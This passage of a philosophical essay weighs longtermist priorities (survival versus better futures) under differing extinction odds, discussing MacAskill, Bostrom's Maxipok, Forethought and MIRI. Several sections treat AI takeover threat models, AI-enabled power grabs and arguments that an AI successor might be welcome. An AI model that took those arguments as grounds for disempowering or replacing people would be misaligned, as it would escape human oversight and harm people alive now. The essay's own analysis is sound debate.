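A person-affecting view doesn't count the people who would have lived later. Someone who does count them may still care less about human extinction if another kind of mind would take humanity's place. MacAskill draws this conclusion about AI in a May 2026 comment under Hutchinson's post. Since he expects AI to settle space whether or not it has disempowered humanity, he writes that AI safety is "about who we want to guide the future". He also expects that in most scenarios where AI disempowers humanity, people would feel fairly content with their loss of control. If so, the community can't count on public alarm to warn it.

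On this view, a misaligned AI and a human dictator with an obedient AI are two versions of the same problem. MacAskill reported a survey of 16 people from the Summit on Existential Security, who ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power above misaligned AI as a priority and put biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed. He also thought the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing such a concentration of power.

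A newcomer to the discussion asked whether AI safety is more about empowering the right people than about aligning any particular system. Nobody answered. The two are hard to separate because alignment lets someone decide what an AI does, and how much good that does depends on who decides. An AI that faithfully served a cruel ruler might be worse than a disobedient one with decent values.

Hutchinson mainly doubts that anyone can have a lasting influence on who guides the future. The effects of most attempts to change the world fade within years or centuries, while extinction is permanent. One commenter replied that people who expect extinction risk to fall usually expect space settlement to reduce it, and that settlement could protect people's values and institutions in the same way. That makes lasting influence more plausible, though ideas can still change in places that are safe from disaster.

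Some people would welcome a handover to AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes several who see AI as humanity's heir. On this view, machines can hibernate and repair themselves, so they could carry life and the human legacy to other planets even if biological humans died out. In the discussion under Hutchinson's post, one commenter called it speciesist to insist that evolution should stop with us. Another compared humanity's position to waking up in a speeding truck and grabbing the wheel because nobody else has. The charge of speciesism has some force against anyone who values humans only for being human. But evolution favours whatever survives and reproduces, which may have nothing to do with what is good.

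Whether an AI would be a worthy successor depends both on whether it is conscious and on what it would do with its power. An AI that enjoyed its own existence might still fill the galaxy with miserable workers.

Even an unaligned AI might do some good. Present systems learn from human writing and, as Hutchinson notes, absorb many human concepts, so their goals may be less alien than people feared ten years ago. But an AI can understand what people value without caring about it, and it might find that unconscious machines do every job more efficiently. If the best futures are as hard to reach as Forethought believes, an AI that isn't aiming for them will probably miss most of their value. Humans might miss most of it too, so the future an AI would create should be compared with the one people would actually create.

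Let *s* be the value of the future under an unaligned AI, as a share of *K*. If every existential catastrophe is an AI takeover,

expected value of the future = *p* × *K* + (1 − *p*) × *sK*.

Preventing a takeover then gains only (1 − *s*) × *K*. Suppose a third project, perhaps research on which values survive when alignment fails, would raise *s* by one percentage point. It would be worth 0.0095 of *K* to Ruth, twice as much as project S, but only 0.0005 of *K* to Tom, about a ninth as much as S and far less than F.

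So a low survival estimate can change the preferred outcome here. Someone who expects AI to take over, and thinks some AI successors would be much better than others, has good reason to work on getting a better one. That reason no longer holds if nobody knows how to influence *s*, which may well be true. Getting a better successor also might not help the eight billion people alive now, since even a worthy one might kill them.

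### If the future would contain more suffering than happiness

Both the hope for a successor and the ordinary case for survival assume that a long future would be good overall. Some people doubt this because technology lets a civilisation create suffering as well as happiness on an enormous scale. People might spread wild animals to other planets, where many could die young from hunger, disease or predators, as they do on Earth. People might also run digital minds as tools without noticing that the minds suffer. A dictator might keep enemies alive to punish them. Such dangers are usually called s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

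A separate argument is about how much suffering should count, rather than what the future will contain. Suppose you would refuse a week of the worst possible torture even if it were followed by unlimited happiness for as long as you liked. If you also think refusing is wise, you may believe that some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to make up for. A huge future would very probably contain some suffering that bad, so even a mostly wonderful one might not be worth having.

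The usual reply is that nobody can picture happiness on that scale, so our reluctance tells us little. People also accept tiny risks of terrible suffering for small pleasures. Anyone who goes out for dinner runs some risk of being kidnapped and tortured, and if no amount of happiness could outweigh torture, it is hard to see why dinner should be worth any risk of it. But people may be ignoring such risks rather than weighing them.

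The best argument that the future has positive expected value is that people and their successors are far more likely to want happiness than suffering, and that deliberate effort produces much more of either than accident does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future devoted to good lives, worth 1,000 units, and a 0.1% chance of one devoted to suffering, worth −1,000. Otherwise, suffering slightly outweighs happiness, for a value of −10. The expected value is 100 − 1 − 9, or about 90 units, even though there is a 90% chance that the future is bad.

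Only a large change would reverse that result. If suffering counts ten times as heavily, the good and bad parts balance, and if it counts for more than that, the future is worse than nothing. The result could also reverse for someone who thinks a deliberately cruel future is much more likely than one in a thousand. On LessWrong, a commenter who expected the powerful to have total control over everyone else asked how veganism was doing. Most people don't want animals to suffer but still pay for factory farming, so good intentions may not protect beings who have no power.

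Even if the future looks bad, human extinction might not improve it. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave wild animals as they are and remove the one species that might someday help them. In the discussion under Hutchinson's post, Matthew Rendall suggested that anyone who thinks wild animals' lives are bad overall might therefore worry more about pandemics than about misaligned AI, which could end all sentient life. He was far from confident that their lives are bad. Hutchinson doubted that settlers would take wild animals to the stars, and thought the most plausible s-risks came from misaligned AI.

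### Making failure less bad

For someone who worries about s-risks, the effect of low survival odds depends on what happens if humanity doesn't survive. If the universe is left empty, Ruth has less to fear than Tom, since she thinks there will probably be nobody left to suffer. If an AI takes over, the result might be much worse than an empty universe.

Suppose that avoiding catastrophe is worth 100 units, nine in ten catastrophes leave a future worth nothing, and the rest leave one worth −100. At Ruth's 5% odds of survival, the expected value is 5 − 9.5, or −4.5 units. At Tom's 95%, it is 94.5. Halving the share of catastrophes that lead to the −100 outcome would gain Ruth 4.75 units and Tom only 0.25. An extra percentage point of survival is worth 1.1 units to either of them, so the halving is worth more than four points of survival to Ruth but less than a quarter of a point to Tom.

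These numbers don't give Ruth a reason to want extinction sooner. An empty universe, valued at zero, would be better than her expected value of −4.5, but halving the worst outcomes would raise that value to +0.25 without killing anyone. Her estimates are also guesses, and eight billion people have a strong claim not to die because of them.

Practical plans are at an early stage. One suffering-focused commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if people can't align AI with human values, they have a duty to at least make it good at building peaceful coalitions. A cooperative AI might get on better with any other civilisations it met, and have less need for threats. Bostrom answered that speed could matter too, because a civilisation that waits too long might be destroyed before it has anything to contribute. The commenter suspected that humanity would rebuild after most disasters, in which case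 there would be no rush.

Developers could also train systems never to threaten suffering or carry out such threats, and governments could protect digital minds before they are common. These measures might not work if alignment had failed. A narrow rule might be easier to teach than the whole of human values, but nobody has shown that it would hold in a system powerful enough to take over.

Partial success at alignment could be more dangerous than complete failure. Another commenter feared that AI would obey a few powerful people, who could then keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Someone replied that servants have no economic use once machines do everything better. The commenter answered that the powerful want to feel dominant, and that this has little to do with economics.

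This possibility also lowers Bostrom's 97% threshold. If one failure in ten condemned people to 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the threshold would be 88%. If those bad years counted ten times as much, it would be 49%. A defender of the paper said Bostrom had left such fates out as arcane, and another commenter replied that fates worse than death happen every day.

Ruth can care about this without giving suffering any special weight. When failure is likely and some failures are much worse than others, influencing which failure happens becomes a large part of what she can achieve. Her low estimate of humanity's survival odds can then shift her aim from avoiding a takeover to making one less terrible. She has no such reason to change her aim if every failure is equally bad or nobody can influence which one happens.

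## Aiming for a better future or for any surviving one

If some failures are much worse than others, successes may also differ greatly in value. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an OK outcome, doesn't account for those differences.

That would do little harm if nearly all OK outcomes were about equally good. Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against the premise that outcomes divide this way, which they call Dichotomy.

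### The premise behind Maxipok

Dichotomy is the claim that nearly all the probability over possible futures sits in two clusters, one where life from Earth adds almost no value to the universe and one where it adds a great deal. Under Dichotomy, nothing people do can move a future into the gap between them. MacAskill and Assadi also grant that people can meaningfully change the chance of ending up in the bad cluster, and that the differences within a cluster are very small compared with the difference between the two. Maxipok then follows, because the only way to do much good is to make the good cluster more likely.

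The higher humanity's survival odds, the smaller the differences within the good cluster must be for survival to remain the better aim. Suppose bad futures are worth nothing and good ones are worth between 90 and 100 units, with an average of 95. On Ruth's 5% estimate, making survival certain would gain about 90 units, while making every surviving future perfect would gain only a quarter of a unit. On Tom's 95% estimate, each change would gain 4.75 units. So even if all surviving futures are at least 90% as good as the best one, Tom has as much to gain from improving the future as from securing it.

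One EA Forum commenter thought MacAskill and Assadi had criticized a version of Maxipok that was too easy to refute. Their precise version says that, in the most important decisions, any action that does nearly as much good as possible must do nearly all of that good by reducing existential risk. The commenter had once broadly accepted Maxipok but might never have accepted a claim that strong.

### Three ways to defend it

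Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually reach the best path of development, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. If every society that reaches 1% of the possible value goes on to reach 90%, there is little point in trying to improve a surviving society now.

MacAskill and Assadi answer with the case of an immortal dictator whose preferences decide everything. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even without a dictator, people could misunderstand what is good, or earlier decisions could prevent them from acting on what they have learned.

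Wealth might make convergence more likely. People get less and less satisfaction from spending more on themselves, but a moral cause can absorb any amount of money. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln *x* + *y*/1,000,000, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on doing good. They will spend the first million on themselves and give away the rest, so they give nothing if they have a million and 99.9% if they have a billion. If future people are enormously rich, even a weak wish to do good could lead them to devote most of the resources in the universe to it.

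However, some selfish wishes have no natural limit either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. The richest person alive may not want more money, but if many people want to be the richest, their combined demand has no limit. And people who spend their fortunes on moral goals may choose the wrong ones. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of building endless temples to a favourite god.

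Another EA Forum commenter thought moral people might still come to agree. Some people want to do whatever is right, and their moral beliefs may converge if they share what they know. Others care about a particular cause, and someone who wants to help chickens may never agree with someone who wants to help cows. If people who want to do whatever is right have most of the power, surviving futures could turn out very similar. But those futures could all share a mistake, and preventing it would then be very valuable. Convergence supports Maxipok only if the resulting futures are good or nobody can influence what they converge on.

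The good futures would also be close together in value if value had a low ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi find this idea appealing. Their common-sense intuition is that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is at least as good as a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of any other future, however good. In a simple version of the view, a future's value is tanh(*w*), where *w* is its total wellbeing in some suitably large unit. The function is almost linear at first, then levels off towards 1. A future with a *w* of 2 gets 96% of the maximum value, so increasing its wellbeing tenfold adds less than 4%.

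A ceiling on value supports Maxipok only if it is low enough that most surviving societies get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. A ceiling also makes the value of present actions depend on distant facts that seem irrelevant, such as how happy people were in ancient societies or whether there are happy aliens. If the universe already contains a vast amount of wellbeing, the curve relating wellbeing to value is practically straight over the small amount humans can add, so someone who believes in the ceiling should act much as if there weren't one.

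A ceiling on good things is also more plausible than a floor under bad ones. A paradise with ten times as many people may not seem ten times as good, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem many times worse. MacAskill and Assadi imagine swapping a certain hell for a gamble between a painless end and a hell ten times the size. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (Their essay gives the condition the wrong way round.)

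If the value of the future has an upper limit but no lower limit, survival may seem worse than extinction. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If an ordinary utopia is near the upper limit, a hell that filled all of them could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gives that hell more than a 1 in 10²² chance would have to conclude that extinction is better than survival, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends. A commenter doubted that the far future would contain many lives worse than nothing, since beings who preferred to die could do so, unless somebody created suffering as a threat. But the owner of a digital mind might be able to restore it from a backup whenever it tried to die.

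MacAskill and Assadi are less sure how to answer the claim that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. They call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium would be the hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium produces more than a thousand times as much value as an ordinary good use of the same resources, a civilisation that doesn't aim for it will achieve almost none of the possible value.

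The value of a surviving future depends on what future people are likely to make, so it isn't enough to point out that most arrangements of matter are worthless. Most arrangements aren't working cars either, but General Motors still makes cars.

The evidence is mixed on how far the most intense human experiences exceed others. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which compresses the extremes, and pleasure may work the same way. Both patterns could hold. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is far better than eating ice cream.

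People's choices are some evidence against the claim. Most people would probably choose ten years as good as their best moments over a 0.1% chance of the best ten years physically possible and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. This suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best moments, but they may not be able to imagine it. A predator can end an animal's chance of having offspring within minutes, and nothing could improve that chance by as much in the same time, so there was more selection pressure for terrible pain than for overwhelming joy. Other kinds of mind might be capable of joys as intense as the worst human pains.

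### Dividing the future

Even if valorium exists, a future could contain a moderate amount of it. Suppose different groups settle different parts of space, the groups that produce valorium get 30% of the star systems, and the others produce almost nothing of value. The future then achieves about 30% of what was possible. Raising that share to 31% would be enormously valuable, but it wouldn't prevent an existential catastrophe.

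A commenter pointed out that the result changes if there are a great many groups. With 1,000 equal groups, each with an independent 10% chance of using its resources well, the total will usually be between 8% and 12% of the possible value. Surviving futures would then be similar in value, and the commenter suggested that their average value would be hard to influence. But this similarity supports Maxipok only if nobody can change that average. If better moral debate before settlement raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, for example, the typical surviving future would be a tenth more valuable.

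Uncertainty also weakens Dichotomy. Someone who is unsure whether futures fall into two clusters has to average over the possibilities, and the average will usually include plenty of futures in between. But if the best futures are much more valuable when Dichotomy is true, its higher stakes could dominate the average.

MacAskill and Assadi think the reasoning behind this exception leads to ever more extreme theories. Someone might let a theory on which the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than the rest outweigh a more likely theory on which they are only ten times better. That person should then also consider theories on which they are 100,000 times or ten billion times better. Unless each theory is at least a hundred times less likely than the one before, the most extreme theory will always outweigh the others.

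### Effects that last

Maxipok might still be right if every other effect of present actions fades. Wars, dictatorships and moral movements have seemed permanent to people living through them, but most have since lost their influence.

This argument creates a problem for defenders of Maxipok, because it implies that some existential catastrophes wouldn't have permanent effects either. If only extinction has permanent effects, the sensible aim is to keep some civilisation descended from humanity going. MacAskill and Assadi point out that an AI takeover wouldn't end such a civilisation, even if the AI killed everyone, so alignment would no longer be a priority. Anyone who works on AI risk for the sake of the far future therefore has to believe that something besides extinction can have permanent effects. To defend Maxipok, they then need a reason to think that moderate changes can't.

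MacAskill and Assadi think that permanent changes this century are at least as likely as extinction. A government could give an AI a constitution to enforce, store exact copies of the AI in different places, and reload the original whenever a copy's goals began to drift. The first division of territory in space could also be permanent, because attackers would have to cross the immense distances between stars, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers hoped to gain. A dictatorship could start without any of this, hold power for ten years, use that time to find ways to stay for another twenty, and then acquire an AI that kept it in power permanently.

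A commenter was less confident that AI could freeze its values. An AI that keeps learning may change how it pursues its goals, and the concepts it uses to understand them could shift too. This makes permanent control less certain, but it applies equally to a misaligned AI that has taken over the world, which people usually treat as a permanent disaster.

The commenter who objected to the strong form of Maxipok offered a better defence of Maxipok: perhaps most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Preventing them would then count as preventing existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already recommend it. The commenter acknowledged exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

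If this estimate is right, much of the disagreement is about terminology. Someone trying to keep a careless constitution from becoming permanent can say they are reducing existential risk, while MacAskill and Assadi would say that person is improving what gets locked in. The two sides still disagree about arrangements that would reduce the future's value by a twentieth or a third.

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends replacing Maxipok with a wider category called grand challenges, which covers any event where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Which events qualify depends on the odds of survival. If *K* stays fixed, a decision must change the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points to reach the threshold using Tom's estimate, but by only 0.005 points using Ruth's.

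### A safer world that is worse to live in

The choice between Maxipok and a broader aim matters most when a safety measure would make the future permanently worse. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a world government ends a 1% risk of extinction but makes every later century 5% worse. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, forming the government lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

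Now suppose a similar government would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 11%. The future is worth 0.10 without the government and 0.11 × 0.95, or 0.1045, with it, a gain of 0.0045. The government adds the same percentage point and causes the same permanent 5% loss, but it is now worth forming because the loss applies to a future that humanity probably won't have. The benefit and the loss are equal when the starting chance of survival is 19%.

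When the odds of survival are this low, removing only the 1% risk of bioterrorism would raise them by less than one percentage point, but a government that stopped companies from racing to build superintelligence might raise them by a point or much more.

A permanent loss of 5% is worth accepting only if it multiplies the chance of survival by more than 1/0.95, or about 1.053. Ruth should accept it if it raises that chance by just over a quarter of a percentage point. Tom would only break even under a government that removed every existential risk.

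Ruth's willingness to make this bargain is dangerous if she is wrong about the odds. If the government raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, the bargain gains 0.007 if Ruth's estimate is right and loses 0.038 if Tom's is. Someone unsure which estimate is right should refuse unless they are at least 84% confident in Ruth's. A temporary emergency measure needs much less confidence, because people can drop it once they learn the danger was smaller than they feared.

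### The sizes of the two shortfalls

The world government example shows that a broader aim can rule out some ways of improving survival. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill makes the stronger claim that the future loses far more value through mediocrity than through catastrophe. He illustrates this with figures close to his own views, an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures that achieve, on average, 10% of the best feasible value. Forethought argues that the second figure is low because only a narrow range of futures is mostly great and society is unlikely to converge on them by default.

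If the best feasible future is worth 1, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average, then the expected value of the future is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving survival at 80% but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large.

The ratio depends heavily on the 80%:

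| Chance of survival | Shortfall in flourishing | Shortfall in survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.855 | 0.005 | 171 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.095 | 1 to 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.099 | 1 to 11 |

The size of the problem of mediocrity relative to catastrophe can be calculated by treating the 10% as a probability, which makes the odds of flourishing 1 to 9, and dividing the odds of survival by the odds of flourishing. Adding one bit to the log odds of survival therefore doubles the ratio. Tom should think mediocrity is by far the bigger problem, while Ruth should think catastrophe is about twice as big. Some readers thought MacAskill's own figure for survival was too high. One complained that he had relied on old sources, including Ord's 2020 estimate and the 2022 forecasting tournament.

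A larger shortfall leaves more to gain, but a given effort may not close much of it. At MacAskill's figures, flourishing work is 36 times as good as survival work only if each removes the same fraction of its own shortfall. The advantage falls to eight to one if each adds one percentage point to its own factor, and to 4.5 to one if each moves the log odds of its own factor by the same amount. If nobody knows how to improve the far future at all, survival work is better however large the flourishing shortfall is.

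MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position. Because of it, he is confident only that flourishing and survival deserve roughly similar priority, not that flourishing deserves more. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) also concludes that the two are of comparable priority. The most promising work MacAskill lists includes giving advanced AI good, reflective values as well as obedience, and preventing a few people from seizing power. He also wants better decisions about space and the rights of digital minds.

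One EA Forum reader thought that survival should mean lasting safety, which may be a long way off. MacAskill replied that later dangers equally reduce the value of work on surviving this century and work on improving the future, and that work on lasting safety, such as making human decisions wiser, looks more like the second kind. If so, Ruth and Tom may both have reason to support it, Ruth because of the dangers after this century and Tom because he expects humanity to survive long enough to face them.

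A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought MacAskill had neglected urgency. The reader argued that if the risk is especially high in the next few years, people could reduce it first and improve the future afterwards. This is good advice for improvements that can wait, but it doesn't help with decisions that people may have to make during those years, such as who will control the first superintelligent systems.

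### Surviving against the odds

Low odds of survival also affect what an improvement project has to plan for. The project does good only if humanity survives, so its planners should picture the futures in which that happens. Tom can picture a world much like the one he already expects, while Ruth has to picture one in which something surprising saved humanity.

A LessWrong writer accepts that MacAskill's argument could hold in principle even at a 99% risk of extinction, if some project could make surviving futures at least 100 times better. But the writer concludes that people shouldn't focus on flourishing when survival is unlikely, because the surviving futures would be strange, unlike one another, and cut off from the present by some upheaval.

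In one possible world, a small group has used AI to seize power. In another, terrorists have attacked data centres and halted AI development. In a third, civilisation has collapsed and most human knowledge is gone. Today's economic trends and political habits would be poor guides to any of these worlds.

Assuming that humanity survives can even change a person's moral beliefs. Someone might suspect that humans are special in a way that would make human-level AI hard to build and animals matter less. Survival is more likely if such AI is hard to build, so assuming survival makes it more likely that humans are special and less likely that animals have the same moral weight as humans. In the writer's example, credence that animals have equal moral weight drops from 59% to 34%.

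Moderate assumptions are enough to produce this result. Suppose there is a 35% chance that humans are special, and that animals have equal weight with 20% probability if humans are special and 80% if they aren't. The overall probability that animals have equal weight is then 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.8, or 59%. If survival is six times as likely when humans are special, assuming survival raises the chance that they are special from 35% to about 76%. The probability that animals have equal weight then falls to 34%.

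Ruth should use 34% when planning rules for how settlers on other planets will treat animals, because those rules will matter only if humanity survives. When deciding whether to eat meat today, she should still use 59%. The distinction matters little for Tom. Futures that end in catastrophe make up only 5% of his total, so even if animals had equal weight in all of them, assuming survival would lower his 59% only to 57%.

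Another difficulty is that humanity could survive in very different ways. Suppose that if governments act about as sensibly as expected, they will allow the creation of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Humanity could then survive because governments were unusually foolish and fought a nuclear war that halted AI development, or because they were unusually wise and responded to early warnings. A project that transfers power from AI companies to governments would probably make the first future worse and the second one better. If these effects are equally large and the two futures equally likely, the project does no good on average. People who disagree about which future is more likely would also disagree about whether to support the project.

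The writer uses an imaginary map to explain why unlikely survivors should differ so much. Each point on the map is a possible world, with the most likely ones near the centre, and red and green markers are scattered over it at random. Humanity goes extinct in worlds whose nearest marker is red and survives in those whose nearest marker is green. If most of the likely worlds are nearest to red markers, the surviving worlds lie in a few green areas that may be far apart.

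Random markers are a large assumption, though. The surviving worlds could all be close together if they depend on the same stroke of luck. The writer gives the example of a single AI training run with a 1% chance of going well, depending on its random starting numbers. In that case, the surviving worlds would be ordinary in every other respect. The writer still expects most surviving worlds to be strange throughout. That seems right for someone who sees many separate causes of doom, but less so for someone whose pessimism rests on one technical problem.

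Finally, whatever saves humanity may undo earlier improvements. If present AI policy leads to extinction, survival would probably take a great upheaval in policy, and careful reforms made beforehand may not last. Project F, which makes the surviving future 5% better, would be worth only a 1% improvement if it had a one in five chance of lasting through the upheaval. For Ruth, project S, which multiplies the odds of survival by 1.1, would then be more than nine times as good as F instead of about twice as good.

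These difficulties make F less valuable, but some improvement projects may still succeed. An upheaval can make it unusually easy for new ideas to be adopted, if people have prepared them in advance. Ways of reasoning and bargaining may be useful after a coup, a war or a treaty, even when detailed policies aren't. The writer planned to discuss possible strategies in a sequel, but warned that none of them looked attractive.

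Forethought is more optimistic about what survivors would be like. It expects flourishing and survival to go together, because a civilisation competent enough to avoid catastrophe is probably better at other things too. That is plausible if wise governments prevent the catastrophe, but not if a collapse does. Ruth therefore has to ask how humanity would survive as well as how likely it is to survive.

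### When the outcome may already be settled

A low probability can also mean different things. Forethought describes a campaigner who gives a bill even odds of passing a city council. The council members may be undecided, in which case lobbying could easily change the result. Or they may all intend to follow the mayor, who has already taken a side, and the campaigner doesn't know which. Lobbying the members is much less useful in the second case, even though the odds are the same.

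Similarly, someone might give flourishing a 10% chance because they think the future is open, or, as Forethought's newsletter puts it, because they are about 90% sure that humanity is effectively doomed to miss it and fairly sure that it is guaranteed if not. Forethought's hidden-difficulty model shows how much the reason matters. In the model, present civilisation is rerun many times with tiny differences at the start, and the underlying chance, *c*, is the fraction of surviving runs that flourish. Nobody knows *c*, so each person has a range of guesses about it.

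As before, a unit of effort moves the log odds by *a* and the chance itself by *a* × *c*(1 − *c*), an amount that Forethought calls movability. Let *m* be the average of someone's guesses about *c*. The average of *c*² is *m*² plus the variance of the guesses, so

expected movability = *a* × [*m*(1 − *m*) − variance].

The more a person's guesses pile up near 0% and 100%, the higher the variance and the less they should expect effort to achieve. In each row of this table, the average chance is 10%:

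| Guesses about the underlying chance | Variance | Expected movability, divided by *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 90% likely to be 1%, 10% likely to be 91% | 0.073 | 0.017 |
| 90% likely to be 0%, 10% likely to be 100% | 0.09 | 0 |

Forethought begins with the Jeffreys prior, a standard way of expressing ignorance about a probability, to choose a range of guesses for flourishing. This prior puts extra weight near 0% and 100%. Under a flat prior, an underlying chance below one in 10,000 would be about a thousand times less plausible than one between 45% and 55%, which seems overconfident for a question this obscure. The Jeffreys prior averages 50% with a variance of 0.125, so on its own it would halve expected movability.

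Forethought then adjusts for evidence about the present world. Humanity doesn't seem to be heading for rigid global government or a complete breakdown of goodwill, but it isn't especially cautious or reflective either, so the outcome looks more open than it might have. Forethought's final guess still puts most of the weight on an underlying chance of flourishing close to zero, with perhaps 10% on chances between 10% and 95% and a small bump near 100%. Being uncertain across this range, rather than knowing the underlying chance, reduces the expected movability of flourishing by about 60%.

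Whether humanity survives may also be more settled than it looks, but Forethought thinks there is better evidence about this. Near misses with nuclear weapons suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, and it isn't obviously impossible either, since humanity can survive with present technology and might proceed cautiously from here. Forethought therefore applies a smaller reduction to survival work, which makes it about twice as promising relative to flourishing work as it was before the adjustment.

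At MacAskill's 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing, that would cut the advantage of flourishing work from 4.5 to about 2.25, if both kinds of work move log odds equally easily. Without the adjustment, someone who gives flourishing a 10% chance should prefer survival work only if the chance of survival is below 10%. If the same factor of two applied at every level of risk, they should prefer survival work whenever the chance of survival is below 55%.

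The factor of two comes from one researcher's rough guesses about two very abstract categories. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the essay, was struck by how small the reductions were, even when the outcome looked almost predetermined. He advised people to focus mainly on how promising particular projects are. The model also assumes *a* is the same whatever the underlying chance, although effort may be far more effective on some problems than on others. For example, an airliner on autopilot might hit the same mountain in every rerun, but a pilot who noticed could easily steer away.

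The same model can reverse Ruth's choice between S and F. The comparison that made S about twice as good as F at a 5% chance of survival treated 5% as the underlying chance. Suppose instead that she is 95% sure the underlying chance is 0.1%, perhaps because she thinks alignment is almost impossible, and gives the remaining 5% probability to an underlying chance of 98%. Her overall estimate is still 5%. But S now adds only about 0.0002 of *K*, because it can do little when survival is either almost impossible or almost certain. F still adds 0.0025, provided that its improvement would last, so it is about 14 times as good as S. Two people who both give humanity a 5% chance of survival could therefore agree about what each project does and still have good reason to choose different ones.

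## What a community can pursue together when its members disagree about the odds

People can work together without agreeing on very much. Thousands of people whose estimates run from below 1% to above 95% may therefore still be able to share an aim, even though two people with the same estimate can reasonably choose different projects.

The residents of a street that is about to flood have a shared goal if they all want to keep the street dry, a shared plan if they agree to build a wall of sandbags at one end, and a division of labour if some fill the bags while others carry them. A shopkeeper who cares only about her stock and a family who care only about their home can share the plan without sharing the goal. Neighbours who share the goal may disagree about whether to build a wall or dig a drain. And people can divide the work without discussing it, if each fills a gap they see in the wall.

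An organisation can adopt a goal because somebody has the authority to choose one. MIRI, for example, decided on its latest change of direction. It also recently published a piece on the threat from superintelligence that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, endorsed on its behalf together with Soares and Yudkowsky. Nobody has the authority to endorse anything for the whole rationalist community. Its aim can only be whatever most of its members are working towards, which can change without anyone deciding to change it, as seems to have happened with many longtermists.

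### MIRI turns to the public

When MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, it hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but still more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

That comparison depends on how likely survival is under each plan. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if someone builds superintelligence soon and a 90% chance if governments halt its development. Someone who gives a halt a 5% chance should then put the overall chance of survival at 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 5.5%, which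 is close to Ruth's estimate. Making a halt one percentage point more likely would add 0.89 points, and doubling the 1% chance of surviving superintelligence would add 0.95. These gains are almost equal, so the choice between policy and research depends on which gain is easier to achieve, and MIRI had changed its mind about that.

MIRI's leaders were pessimistic long before they changed their plan. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks humanity is more likely than not to have less than ten years left, and that he stopped saving for retirement about ten years ago. MIRI was then working on the mathematics of alignment, so his pessimism has been compatible with two very different plans.

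Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall praise from the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who presumably share few other aims. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years fell short of its $6 million target, raising just over $1.8 million plus $1.6 million in matching funds (MIRI 2025). Some donors who had funded technical research may not have wanted to fund public campaigning, but the total is weak evidence of what donors thought of the new plan because the target was ambitious and the gap between fundraisers was long.

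In June, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis, and described the organisation's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt. In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user was glad that MIRI was investing in communication but complained that the video advertisement doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone, so viewers might come away convinced only that extinction is bad, which they already believed. A commenter thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

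### The longtermist drift

Hutchinson contrasts longtermists' present interest in concentrated power with their focus on extinction ten years ago. One commenter agreed with Hutchinson about the past two years but remembered more talk of positive visions a decade ago. The focus on extinction may therefore have been temporary.

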